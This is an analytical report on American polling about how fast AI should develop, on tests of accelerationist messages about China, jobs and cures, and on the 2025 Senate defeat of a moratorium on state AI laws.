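| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), 2025 | Keep safety and security rules, even if slower | 80% | As quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 9% |
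| Balara (Fox News), December 2025 | Carefully, to manage risks to the US | about 80% | Rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | about 20% |
| Balara (Fox News), May 2026 | Protect public interests | 80% | Promote innovation | 19% |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation, because of potential risks | 59% | Minimal regulation, to promote innovation | 25% |

The faster option does much better here than "too slow" did in the pace polls, mostly because people can no longer choose "about right". Suppose 100 people answer the way AP-NORC's sample did. About 64 say AI is moving too fast, 27 say the pace is about right and 8 say it is too slow. If the same people then split between careful and rapid development as Fox's respondents did in December, about 80 choose careful and 20 choose rapid. If those 80 include all 64 who said "too fast" and those 20 include all 8 who said "too slow",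 then about 16 of the people in the middle chose careful and about 12 chose rapid. More than half of the people who chose rapid development would therefore be people who were satisfied with the current pace.

In Gallup's poll, 9% chose the fast option, less than half the 23% in Harris' poll. Excluding the 11% who told Gallup they were unsure raises its figure only to 10%. A more likely explanation for the gap is that Harris paired speed with earlier breakthroughs, while Gallup paired it with weaker protection for people's data. When the Future of Life Institute offered "as quickly as possible" with no benefit attached, 5% chose it, though the question was about expert-level and superhuman AI, which may sound more alarming than AI in general.

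Support for faster or freer AI development is between 19% and 25% when the pollster gives a reason for it, and between 5% and 9% when the question mentions only speed. The six polls used different samples, so they can't prove that giving a reason raised support. But the pattern suggests that Leicht is right to tell accelerationists to find a better story than "hands off".

The trade-off questions may also exaggerate the conflict. When AP-NORC let people rate each priority separately, about half said it was highly important for the government to promote technological innovation, and about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control. In the later YouGov poll, 65% agreed with a statement, originally by Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, that AI will open up ways of doing things that nobody can yet imagine. Andreessen is therefore partly right that most people like progress,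 but most also think AI is coming too fast.

### Party, sex, age and use of AI

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to say AI is moving too fast, but YouGov and AP-NORC both found that majorities in each party say so. The gap was nine points in YouGov's early May poll (77% to 68%) and five in the later one (71% to 66%). By September, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said so, a gap of 22 points. Trump had come out against slowing AI by then, and Republicans may have followed him. But AP-NORC and YouGov use different samples, and Democrats were already more worried in March, when Quinnipiac found that 49% of them were very concerned about AI, compared with 28% of Republicans.

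Democrats and Republicans differ less on the trade-off questions. Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans favored keeping safety rules, and in Fox's May poll, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans favored protecting the public. Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

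Women are warier of AI than men. Fox found them more likely to say the use of AI is moving too fast and to prefer careful development. In Quinnipiac's poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned, and women were more likely to say AI had moved faster than they expected. Fox also found that white voters were more likely than nonwhite voters to say AI was moving too fast.

The results by age conflict. In YouGov's early May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over said "too fast", compared with 64% of those under 30. The Pew Research Center (2026) found almost no difference, with between 61% and 65% of every age group giving that answer. Ortutay and Sanders describe people under 30 as more concerned than people over 60. Fox found age differences in both directions. Younger voters were more cautious than the oldest in December 2025, but less likely to say "too fast" a month later. In May,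 66% of younger voters put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of those 65 and over.

Some of this is probably noise. A sample of 1,000 voters might include 150 people under 30, which gives a margin of error of about eight points for that group. The wording may also explain part of it, because Fox's December question mentioned China, and rivalry with China may appeal more to older voters. The 22-point gap in May is too large to be noise, but that question was about innovation, which young people can value without wanting AI companies to move faster.

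Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots in early 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although it had changed the question slightly. Accelerationists can argue that when people say AI is moving too fast but still use ChatGPT, their behavior is better evidence of what they want than their poll answers, because using a product takes more effort than complaining to a pollster.

People can use today's AI models without wanting the next ones sooner. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% to 28%), yet in Pew's survey the two groups were about equally likely to say AI was advancing too quickly. Rutgers found that 48% of people who use AI every day were worried about it, compared with half of Americans overall. People may also have little choice about using AI, since an employee whose colleagues all work with a chatbot can't easily refuse.

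In Fox's January poll, however, 45% of voters under 30 said AI had helped them personally, compared with 26% of all voters, and they were less likely than the oldest voters to say AI development was too fast. Men under 45 also often reported being helped. These results roughly fit what "anton" told the e/acc founders, that support would follow benefits. But 53% of voters said AI had made little difference to their lives, so his prediction has hardly been tested.

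The small group that wants faster AI development trusts the technology more. Of those who told Gallup that AI should develop as quickly as possible, 56% trusted it at least somewhat to make fair decisions, compared with 30% of those who preferred to keep the rules.

### What has changed since 2023

Two polls asked about slowing AI down. In August 2023, the AI Policy Institute found that 72% of respondents preferred to slow it down, and in March 2026, Ipsos found that 66% agreed with a statement in favor of doing so. The six-point difference could easily come from the wording, so it doesn't mean that opinion has moved toward the accelerationists. None of the five polls on the pace of AI development goes back far enough to show whether it has.

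Polls on how people feel about AI suggest that worry has grown, though not steadily or on every measure. Fox found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up seven points from two years earlier. Among voters under 30, the rise was 13 points. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Rutgers found that 30% of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024.

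The share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life barely changed, from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026, according to the Pew Research Center. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years after 2023, to 31%, then fell to 27%, with the sharpest drop among young adults. Trust was still higher than in 2023 or 2024.

The 72% result weakens David Sacks's claim that a campaign by wealthy donors caused the public's distrust of AI, because the poll came only nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Either the campaign worked very quickly or most people reached their view without it. Accelerationists can reply that the poll's sponsor had an interest in the result, and that they have never paid for a mass campaign in favor of speed. Three years of manifestos and podcasts aimed at engineers are little evidence of what such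 a campaign could do.

### How much thought is behind the answers

Few people know what the right speed for AI development would be, or how they would recognize it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 34% said they knew "just some" about AI and 19% "hardly anything". An accelerationist might therefore dismiss the answer "too fast" as a reflex that would disappear if people learned more.

In Quinnipiac's poll, people who said they knew more about AI were more likely to be very concerned about it. The share was 31% among those who said they knew hardly anything, 35% among those who knew just some, 39% among those who knew a good amount and 50% among those who knew a great deal. The last group was also the most likely to be very excited, at 12%, so knowledge may make people feel more strongly in both directions. The poll relied on people's own estimates of their knowledge, and the concern figures don't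 measure views on the pace of development. Still, the results don't support the idea that ignorance is the main cause of the public's caution, because concern should then fall as knowledge rises.

Most people also don't seem to be repeating the most alarming warnings they have heard. In the later YouGov poll, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, but only 22% agreed with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence. Half disagreed. This fits Matthew Adelstein's reply to Sacks that the public's fears are more ordinary than the donors'. His description may become less accurate over time, because CBS found in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

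The stronger objection is that voters may sincerely think AI development is too fast and still not care much about it. Bores' organization asked its 1,502 voters which issues mattered to them, and Gold reports that AI came last of 13. If that is right, a candidate who disagrees with two-thirds of voters about the pace of AI may lose very few of them.

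## Whether a reason for speed changes voters' answers

Accelerationists usually give voters a reason for speed. They say that the United States has to beat China, or that AI will bring jobs, cures and lower prices. Pollsters can measure the effect of such a reason with a message test. In the best kind, they choose people at random to read an argument and compare their answers with those of people who read nothing, so any difference larger than chance would explain must come from the argument.

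Most tests of the accelerationists' arguments are weaker than that because they ask everyone in the sample the same trade-off question. The results show which side wins under one wording, but not how many people changed their answers because of the reason given for speed.

### Staying ahead of China

Americans want their country to lead in AI, at least when nobody mentions downsides. In a spring survey of 2,000 adults, reported in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and more than a third gave it a 10. Many also think the United States is behind. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center found that three times as many Americans said China was more advanced in AI as said the United States was, though many weren't sure.

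In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules for AI and keeping the lead over China. According to Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, a majority chose the rules, and even among Republicans more people wanted regulation than opposed it. Swartz doesn't give the percentages, so the majority may have been narrow. The firm had found much the same in March 2025, when most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, but most also preferred stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive.

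In March 2026, Napolitan News Service asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk. Forty-three percent chose letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, and 33% chose strict regulation that might let a country like China take the lead. That ten-point gap is far smaller than the one in Fox's December poll, which also asked voters to choose between caution and competing with China. The gap may be smaller because Napolitan asked about risks, while Fox asked people what they wanted.

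The China argument did best in a poll by a conservative group, America's New Majority Project (2024). Its pollster told people that slowing AI could make "China and the Chinese Communist Party" the world leader, then asked whether that or rapid AI development was the greater risk to Americans' safety. More people chose China, on the left as well as the right, but they had just read an argument for only one side. The group also found that 66% of Americans, including 66% of Republicans, preferred policies to limit rapid AI development. Although it has some sympathy for the China argument, it advised its readers that the threat from China "can soften support for restrictions" but that rapid development was still a minority position. That seems right, since people can fear China winning without wanting American companies to hurry.

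### Jobs and growth

In March 2026, Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats, asked 6,594 people what the government's priority should be as AI grows (*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*). One option was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit". The other was to give companies incentives to innovate so that America outcompetes the world, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs in the US". Helping workers won 58% to 20% overall and 50% to 24% among Trump voters.

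A voter who picks the first option gives up somebody else's profits, while a voter who picks the second makes the much larger sacrifice of accepting that Americans will lose their jobs. No accelerationist would defend the second option in those words, because accelerationists argue that AI will create jobs. The question measures how persuasive voters find global competition as a reason for speed once an opponent has tied it to layoffs.

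Accelerationists would have trouble convincing voters that AI won't cause widespread job losses, though. When Blue Rose Research asked another 2,716 people about leaders who say it won't, 26% trusted the statement and 67% didn't. More people, 36%, trusted a vaguer promise that AI's productivity will benefit everyone, but 56% didn't. In December 2025, Napolitan News Service found that 27% of voters thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminates in the long run, while 49% thought it would not. Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reports that 42% of Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, as do 51% of his other voters.

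Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran the best experiment on the jobs argument, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). In the autumn of 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, randomly assigning some to read a statement by a fictitious politician and others to read nothing. In one version, which is close to an accelerationist stump speech, the politician said that AI and automation would raise productivity and create jobs, and promised policies to keep the country at the cutting edge.

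The optimistic statement had a small effect. Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Reading the statement lowered that by 2.6 percentage points and raised support for tax credits and subsidies for innovation by 3.3 points. The researchers then offered everyone a choice of petitions. Readers of the optimistic statement were less willing to sign the pessimistic petition but no more willing to sign the optimistic one, so the statement seems to have eased a few people's opposition without winning supporters.

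When Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the respondents about two months later, the effects on policy views had disappeared. An accelerationist could fairly reply that nobody would expect the effects of three paragraphs to last that long, and that a real campaign repeats its message for months.

British voters seem no easier to persuade with economic growth. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* describes a survey of 2,774 adults who had to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six subjects, including child safety and access to health data. On every subject, at least three times as many chose safety as chose economic opportunity.

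### Cures and cheaper goods

Medicine is the only area where most Americans expect AI to help. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% expected a positive effect on medical research, compared with 19% for the economy. A campaign that promised cures would therefore appeal to a belief that most of its audience already held.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing pro-AI arguments. Toscano and Stone work with the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that opposes letting federal law override state AI laws (preemption). They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and showed them quotations from well-known people without naming the speakers.

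Of the three AI enthusiasts quoted, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman drew the most agreement. His passage about faster scientific progress and a better quality of life had 38% of voters agreeing and 18% disagreeing. For David Sacks's call to cut red tape, help American companies win and build the most AI infrastructure, 35% agreed and 21% disagreed. Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is "a moral obligation" split voters almost evenly, with 32% agreeing and 31% disagreeing. More voters, 60%, agreed with a quotation from Pope Leo XIV asking AI's builders to "cultivate moral discernment".

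Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans are skeptical of accelerationism, but their figures show more support than that suggests. More voters agreed than disagreed with a quotation from Sacks that comes close to a demand for speed. However, the quotation mentioned no downsides, and about 44% of voters neither agreed nor disagreed with it. Science was also only a few points more popular than deregulation as a reason for speed, so offering voters a better reason may help less than accelerationists hope.

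Neither Altman's quotation nor the Annenberg question involved accepting a risk in exchange for a cure. The 2025 Harris poll came closer, and 23% of respondents chose earlier breakthroughs even if that meant mistakes. "Breakthroughs" is vague, though. Many more people, especially those with a sick parent, might accept that trade for an Alzheimer's treatment five years sooner, but nobody seems to have published an experiment that offers voters anything so specific.

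Cheaper goods have had even less attention as a reason for speed. *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, suggests that effects on prices, and not only on employment, may drive public support. That would help accelerationists, because everybody buys things, while only some people would get one of the new jobs. But many voters already connect AI with electricity prices, and only 14% of the Annenberg respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs.

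Positive messages about AI and the environment can also shift opinion on AI policy. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a randomized experiment with 2,142 Americans. A positive message about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to adopt AI. Such a message might help accelerationists, though support for subsidizing AI use is not the same as support for faster development.

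### Choosing between candidates

Voters in an election can't choose an AI policy separately from a candidate's party, record and other promises. Researchers can imitate this with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between pairs of invented candidates whose features are assigned at random. Suppose the features are party, tax policy and a position on AI. If candidates who want faster AI win 460 of their 1,000 match-ups, and candidates who want slower AI win 540 of theirs, the difference is eight percentage points. Because of the random assignment, both groups have about the same mix of parties and tax policies, so the difference must come from the AI position. Researchers can also compare it with the effect of party or tax policy to get some idea of how much the issue matters to voters.

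No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with a candidate who promises faster AI as such. The closest large conjoint experiment used policy proposals instead of candidates. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and showed them pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to promote innovation or ensure safety, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international.

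People were 12 points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, an effect about four times as large as either of the others. Because one proposal in every pair had to win, safety proposals won roughly 56% of the time and innovation proposals 44%. These averages understate the preference for safety because they include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim and the choice had to depend on something else. If half the pairs were like that, safety won about 62% to 38% in the rest.

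Even so, 38% is well above the roughly 20% that speed usually gets in a trade-off question. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't ask anyone to accept mistakes or lost jobs for innovation, and their respondents had other features to consider. As in Fox's May poll, though, people who chose "innovation" didn't necessarily want faster development. Americans, Britons and Germans were among those who cared most about safety, while in China the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance.

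Toscano and Stone told each respondent about one candidate for Congress, a Democrat or a Republican chosen at random, who held one of three positions on AI. They then asked whether this made the respondent more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but respondents had no rival candidate to consider and no other issue to weigh against AI. Toscano and Stone also advise readers to treat people's reports about their votes cautiously.

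The position closest to supporting faster AI development was faster permits for power plants that supply AI data centers, and it hurt candidates among Democratic voters. Republicans across the country were fairly neutral, and in the most Republican states the paper describes the damage as "extremely modest" at most. Support for preemption hurt Republican candidates considerably more in those states. The position that clearly helped candidates was making AI companies liable for harm to children, which was popular with both parties.

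Toscano and Stone write that there are "absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners for elected officials". They tested only two pro-AI positions, and neither came with a benefit for the voter, so that conclusion is too broad. Their results suggest that a Republican candidate might be able to support building power plants quickly without losing votes, but shouldn't expect to gain any.

Candidates who want to protect people from AI may not gain many votes either. In *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation?*, Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues (2024) tested candidates' promises to protect workers from technological change. According to Battiston and colleagues, these promises win less support than promises to protect workers from offshoring or immigration.

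Blue Rose combined experiments on more than 1,000 political videos and found that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. The sample script predicts that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. It then promises everyone who loses a job a new one, along with protected income, health care and housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. Voters may have liked this video because they want slower AI or because they want the benefits it promises, such as free health care.

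### The case for a pro-AI majority

City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, has published the strongest case that supporters of AI can build a majority. The argument relies on a January 2026 survey of 1,029 likely voters. *The New Politics of American Business*, by the polling firm Echelon Insights, sorts these voters into seven groups based on their opinions of 13 industries. The table gives each group's net favorability toward AI companies (the percentage with a favorable view minus the percentage with an unfavorable one).

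| Group | Share of electorate | Net favorability of AI companies | 2024 presidential margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive Deployers | 13% | +84 | Trump +6 |
| Center-Right Abundance | 17% | +56 | Trump +50 |
| Center-Left Abundance | 12% | −6 | Harris +82 |
| Passive Youth | 18% | −27 | Harris +23 |
| Anti-Green Right | 17% | −33 | Trump +56 |
| Industry Pragmatists | 12% | −65 | Harris +4 |
| Old School Greens | 10% | −91 | Harris +50 |

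The Aggressive Deployers are mostly men, younger than average, and view every industry in the survey favorably. City Journal combines them with the Center-Right Abundance group, optimistic Republicans who trust most technologies, to get a base of 30%. Adding the Center-Left Abundance group, Democrats who like technology in general and are only slightly negative about AI, would bring this to 42%. Reaching 50% would then require eight points from Passive Youth, or 44% of that group's 18 points. City Journal therefore argues that supporters of AI don't need to win over its firmest opponents.

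The sum counts every member of the first three groups as a supporter. But a net favorability of +56 means that at most 78% of the Center-Right Abundance group has a favorable view, since 78 minus 22 is 56. By the same calculation, at most 92% of Aggressive Deployers do. That reduces the base from 30% of the electorate to about 25%. If every Center-Left Abundance voter joined, the total would be 37%, and reaching 50% would take more than 70% of Passive Youth.

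Since some supporters belong to the hostile groups, the whole sample is a useful check on this. In January, 35% had a favorable view of AI companies, 44% had an unfavorable one and 21% had no opinion. To reach 50% without converting any opponents, AI's supporters would have to win over about 70% of the people with no opinion.

Echelon Insights describes an easier goal: getting favorable views of AI companies to outnumber unfavorable ones. The companies started nine points short. If the Center-Left Abundance group came to like them as much as the Center-Right group does, the gap would shrink to about two points, and a 12-point improvement among Passive Youth would close it. This is mathematically possible, but it requires a 62-point swing in the Center-Left group, which voted for Harris by 82 points, while a Republican president is AI's most prominent champion.

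Voters have also become less positive about programs like ChatGPT. Napolitan News Service found in July 2025 that voters thought such programs were good for America by 48% to 28%. By March 2026, the two sides were tied at 39%.

City Journal calls its program for the coalition "diffusionism", which emphasizes access to AI rather than speed. The aim is to put AI's abilities into as many hands as possible, so that a small firm can afford legal analysis or a person with no training can build software. City Journal cites a study of customer-support workers in which an AI assistant raised output by 14% on average and by 34% among the least experienced. Diffusionism would still require faster permits, more power plants and more data centers, so it would give accelerationists much of what they want. But voters who joined the coalition for access and opportunity might leave if they decided that a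 few large companies were keeping the gains. City Journal offers no test of this message on voters.

Even majority support in a survey would be hard to turn into votes. The two pro-AI groups lean toward Trump, while the groups they need to recruit lean toward Harris, and few of those voters would change parties over AI. Party primaries are a further problem, since Echelon Insights found that nearly half of the Trump voters most likely to turn out in 2026 belonged to the Anti-Green Right, who view AI companies unfavorably by a net 33 points.

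### When the other side replies

People in a message test usually read an argument once, carefully, and without hearing a rebuttal. Battiston and colleagues required respondents to correctly answer questions about the statement before continuing. Outside these tests, voters hear political messages while doing something else, often from people they distrust, and the other side can respond.

In the same experiment, a second group read a pessimistic statement about lost jobs and worse working conditions. The share who wanted politicians to intervene rose by 6.7 points, more than twice the effect of the optimistic statement. A third group read a balanced statement with arguments from both sides. Demand for intervention in this group was 4.0 points higher than among people who read nothing, and willingness to sign the optimistic petition was 3.4 points lower. The jobs argument therefore helped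 accelerationists slightly when presented alone, but presenting it with the reply reduced support for the "hands off" position.

The balanced statement kept some of the optimistic statement's benefits. It raised support for innovation tax credits by 3.6 points, so some readers who wanted politicians to intervene may have wanted them to promote AI development.

A reply about household costs could weaken the case for speed more. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports that support for a local data center halved when the poll question included a $10 increase in monthly energy bills. A candidate whose argument about China polls well could still lose the debate to an opponent who talks about electricity bills. The Rainey Center, a think tank, found that the China argument for data centers still mattered to voters but that local concerns were gaining on it. *Views of AI and data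 centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) tested approaches to building more data centers and found that the most popular one protected consumers from both high costs and environmental harm.

Opposition to AI can also weaken when voters are offered safeguards. In a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, reported in AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57% wanted to ban a local data center when the alternative was to build it with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was to build it with safeguards. Voters also preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful AI, by 66% to 21%. An accelerationist candidate who offered such standards could probably beat an opponent who wanted to stop AI. But the candidate would have to give up a "hands off" position, because voters in the same survey preferred the standards to no regulation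 by 78% to 8%.

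## The campaign in Congress to stop states from regulating AI

Politicians rarely vote on how fast AI should develop. The closest Congress has come is voting on preemption, in which a federal law would override state AI laws. Congress had passed little on AI by 2025, so states had written most of the rules. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws in force that July, with nearly 1,000 more pending.

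A moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, without a federal law to replace them, is close to a demand for faster AI development because it removes limits on AI companies without offering voters a specific benefit. But members of Congress can oppose it without wanting slower AI, for example because they think states should make their own laws.

### Ten years in a budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed the moratorium on state AI regulation in 2024, according to the Associated Press's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). In May 2025, House Republicans put it into the budget bill that President Trump called "big, beautiful". The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems,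 as the law firm DLA Piper quotes it. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that a late change exempted state laws with criminal penalties.

The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. The vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium because the bill also covered taxes, immigration and much of Trump's domestic agenda (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

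The Senate's rules were the next obstacle. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* describes how Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, got around this by making the ban a condition of federal broadband funding.

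Accounts differed on how much money states stood to lose by regulating AI. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that they would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said in the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that the bill held all $42 billion of the existing broadband program hostage. Averaged over 50 states, those totals are $10 million and $840 million per state.

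A late version of the text in the Congressional Record (2025) can be read both ways. A state that never took the new money would lose nothing. But if a state took some and then enforced its AI laws, officials could withdraw "grant funds awarded" to it, and the clause does not limit this to money from the new fund. Cruz had offered the new money as a benefit tied to the moratorium, but his opponents were able to present it as a threat to money states were already expecting.

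### One rulebook or fifty

Supporters mostly argued that companies cannot work under 50 sets of rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Cruz in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with them all (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). The argument is strongest for small companies. If each state's law cost a company $40,000 in legal fees, laws in 25 states would cost it $1 million. Microsoft would hardly notice that expense, but it might equal a year's payroll for a startup with five engineers.

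But large companies wanted the moratorium too. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) calls it the top priority of firms including Microsoft and Meta. A company can also often comply with differing state laws by following the strictest one everywhere, so its costs multiply only if the laws conflict or each requires its own paperwork. Eric Lucero, a Republican state lawmaker in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that many other industries already deal with different state and local rules.

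Supporters of the moratorium also said that state laws would help China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House AI czar David Sacks supported the measure, as did the Meta-backed American Edge Project, which said that China would benefit if it failed. Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, wrote that the moratorium stopped "blue states like California and New York" from handing the future to China.

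The opponents' main reply was that nothing would replace the state laws. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, made this argument on June 3 in a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025). Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She made the same argument to lawmakers, writing that without federal action, the moratorium gave AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

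Many of the most effective opponents of the moratorium were Republicans. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led a letter against it from a majority of the party's governors. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also opposed it. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, so did the House Freedom Caucus, a group of the party's most conservative members. Some objected on grounds of states' rights, while others distrusted the technology companies, which they accused of stifling conservative speech on social media during the pandemic. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists".

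This put two parts of Trump's coalition on opposite sides. The investors and technology executives who had joined it in 2024 wanted the state laws gone, while populists such as the podcaster Steve Bannon wanted to keep them to restrain those executives. Few people on either side asked for slower AI. Daniel Cochrane of Heritage said that everyone in the conservative movement agreed on the need to beat China and that "we have different prescriptions for doing so".

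### The five-year compromise

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the loudest opponent in her party. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or voice (Axios, *Blackburn AI pause deal off*, 2025).

The exceptions in the Congressional Record text protected such laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, restricts AI tools that copy a singer's voice without consent. If a company had successfully argued that checking every song for copied voices was a disproportionate burden, Tennessee would have had to choose between enforcing its law and keeping the money.

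The text also exempted any state law whose "primary purpose and effect" was to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up its permits. States could therefore keep passing laws to speed up AI development but could not enforce most laws that might slow it down. This is the best evidence that the measure was meant to speed up AI development as well as make the rules uniform, because a bill meant only to prevent a patchwork of state laws would have had no reason to favor one kind over the other.

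Consumer and children's groups immediately attacked the "burden" wording. On Monday morning, Davis asked Bannon for the first hour of his show, *War Room*, and urged its audience to call their senators, according to The Verge's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Blackburn left the deal that evening. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes her statement that the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed its own on children's safety and privacy.

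Just after 4 a.m. on July 1, Cruz told the Senate that the compromise would have passed easily and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". He then withdrew it, saying that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", and suggested removing the whole section by a voice vote, which doesn't record how each senator voted. Blackburn asked for a roll call. At 4:24 a.m., according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025), the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with Cruz voting for removal.

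### What the 99 to 1 vote shows

The vote count exaggerates how many senators opposed the moratorium, because its sponsor had given up before the vote. The Financial Express' *House Republicans include a 10 year ban on US states regulating AI* quotes Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, as saying in May, "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states." He and Cruz both voted to remove the moratorium.

A few hours earlier, the vote had looked close. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes a reporter who counted three likely Republican votes against the moratorium after Blackburn changed her mind. If those three had joined all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, the amendment to remove the moratorium would have failed on a 50-50 tie. A fourth Republican would have passed it 51 to 49. Davis said at the time that there were more than three, and he was probably right, but the moratorium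 was still heading for a narrow defeat, which became lopsided when Cruz conceded.

People on both sides thought the outcome had been in doubt. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, said that "just hours earlier it looked like the moratorium might have survived".

The single vote to keep it isn't very informative either. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who cast it, opposed the whole budget bill, and Mowshowitz says Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle. The Senate's log mostly fits that explanation, although earlier that night Tillis had joined the other Republicans on a procedural vote in favor of an amendment about teachers.

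There is good evidence that state officials influenced the result. Forty attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states had objected, and Blackburn mentioned governors, legislators and attorneys general in her speech. Children's safety and the music industry also mattered, at least to Blackburn, and Cruz had no compromise to offer without her. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) names her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for a children's online safety law as her main motives.

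The evidence about voters is weaker. The Verge reports that the campaign on Bannon's show led to about 9,000 contacts with senators, and Senate staff gave Bannon and Davis much of the credit. But that averages 90 per senator, and the callers were fans of a political show whose host had asked them to call. Senators may have taken the calls as a sign of what Republican primary voters would think. Blackburn had a particular reason to care about opinion in Tennessee, since five weeks later she announced that she was running for governor.

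Fear of voters may also explain why so few senators voted for the moratorium once its defeat was certain, even though a symbolic vote for it might have pleased the technology industry. Cruz's remark that his colleagues would rather not vote suggests that they saw a recorded vote as a liability, though some may have just followed his lead.

In the vote, senators refused to give AI companies a long exemption from state law with no federal law in exchange, which is a narrower position than wanting AI to slow down. In Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), Cantwell says the result would allow a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI while still protecting consumers". Mowshowitz, who worries about AI causing a catastrophe, found that such worries had essentially nothing to do with the moratorium's defeat.

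### The defense bill and the executive order

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised after the vote to keep working for preemption. In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defense bill, which Congress can't easily refuse to pass. Over the summer, Trump had said nothing specific in public about the moratorium, and Davis says he had advised the president by text to stay neutral. This time Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and other Republicans objected, and the leaders dropped the idea in early December.

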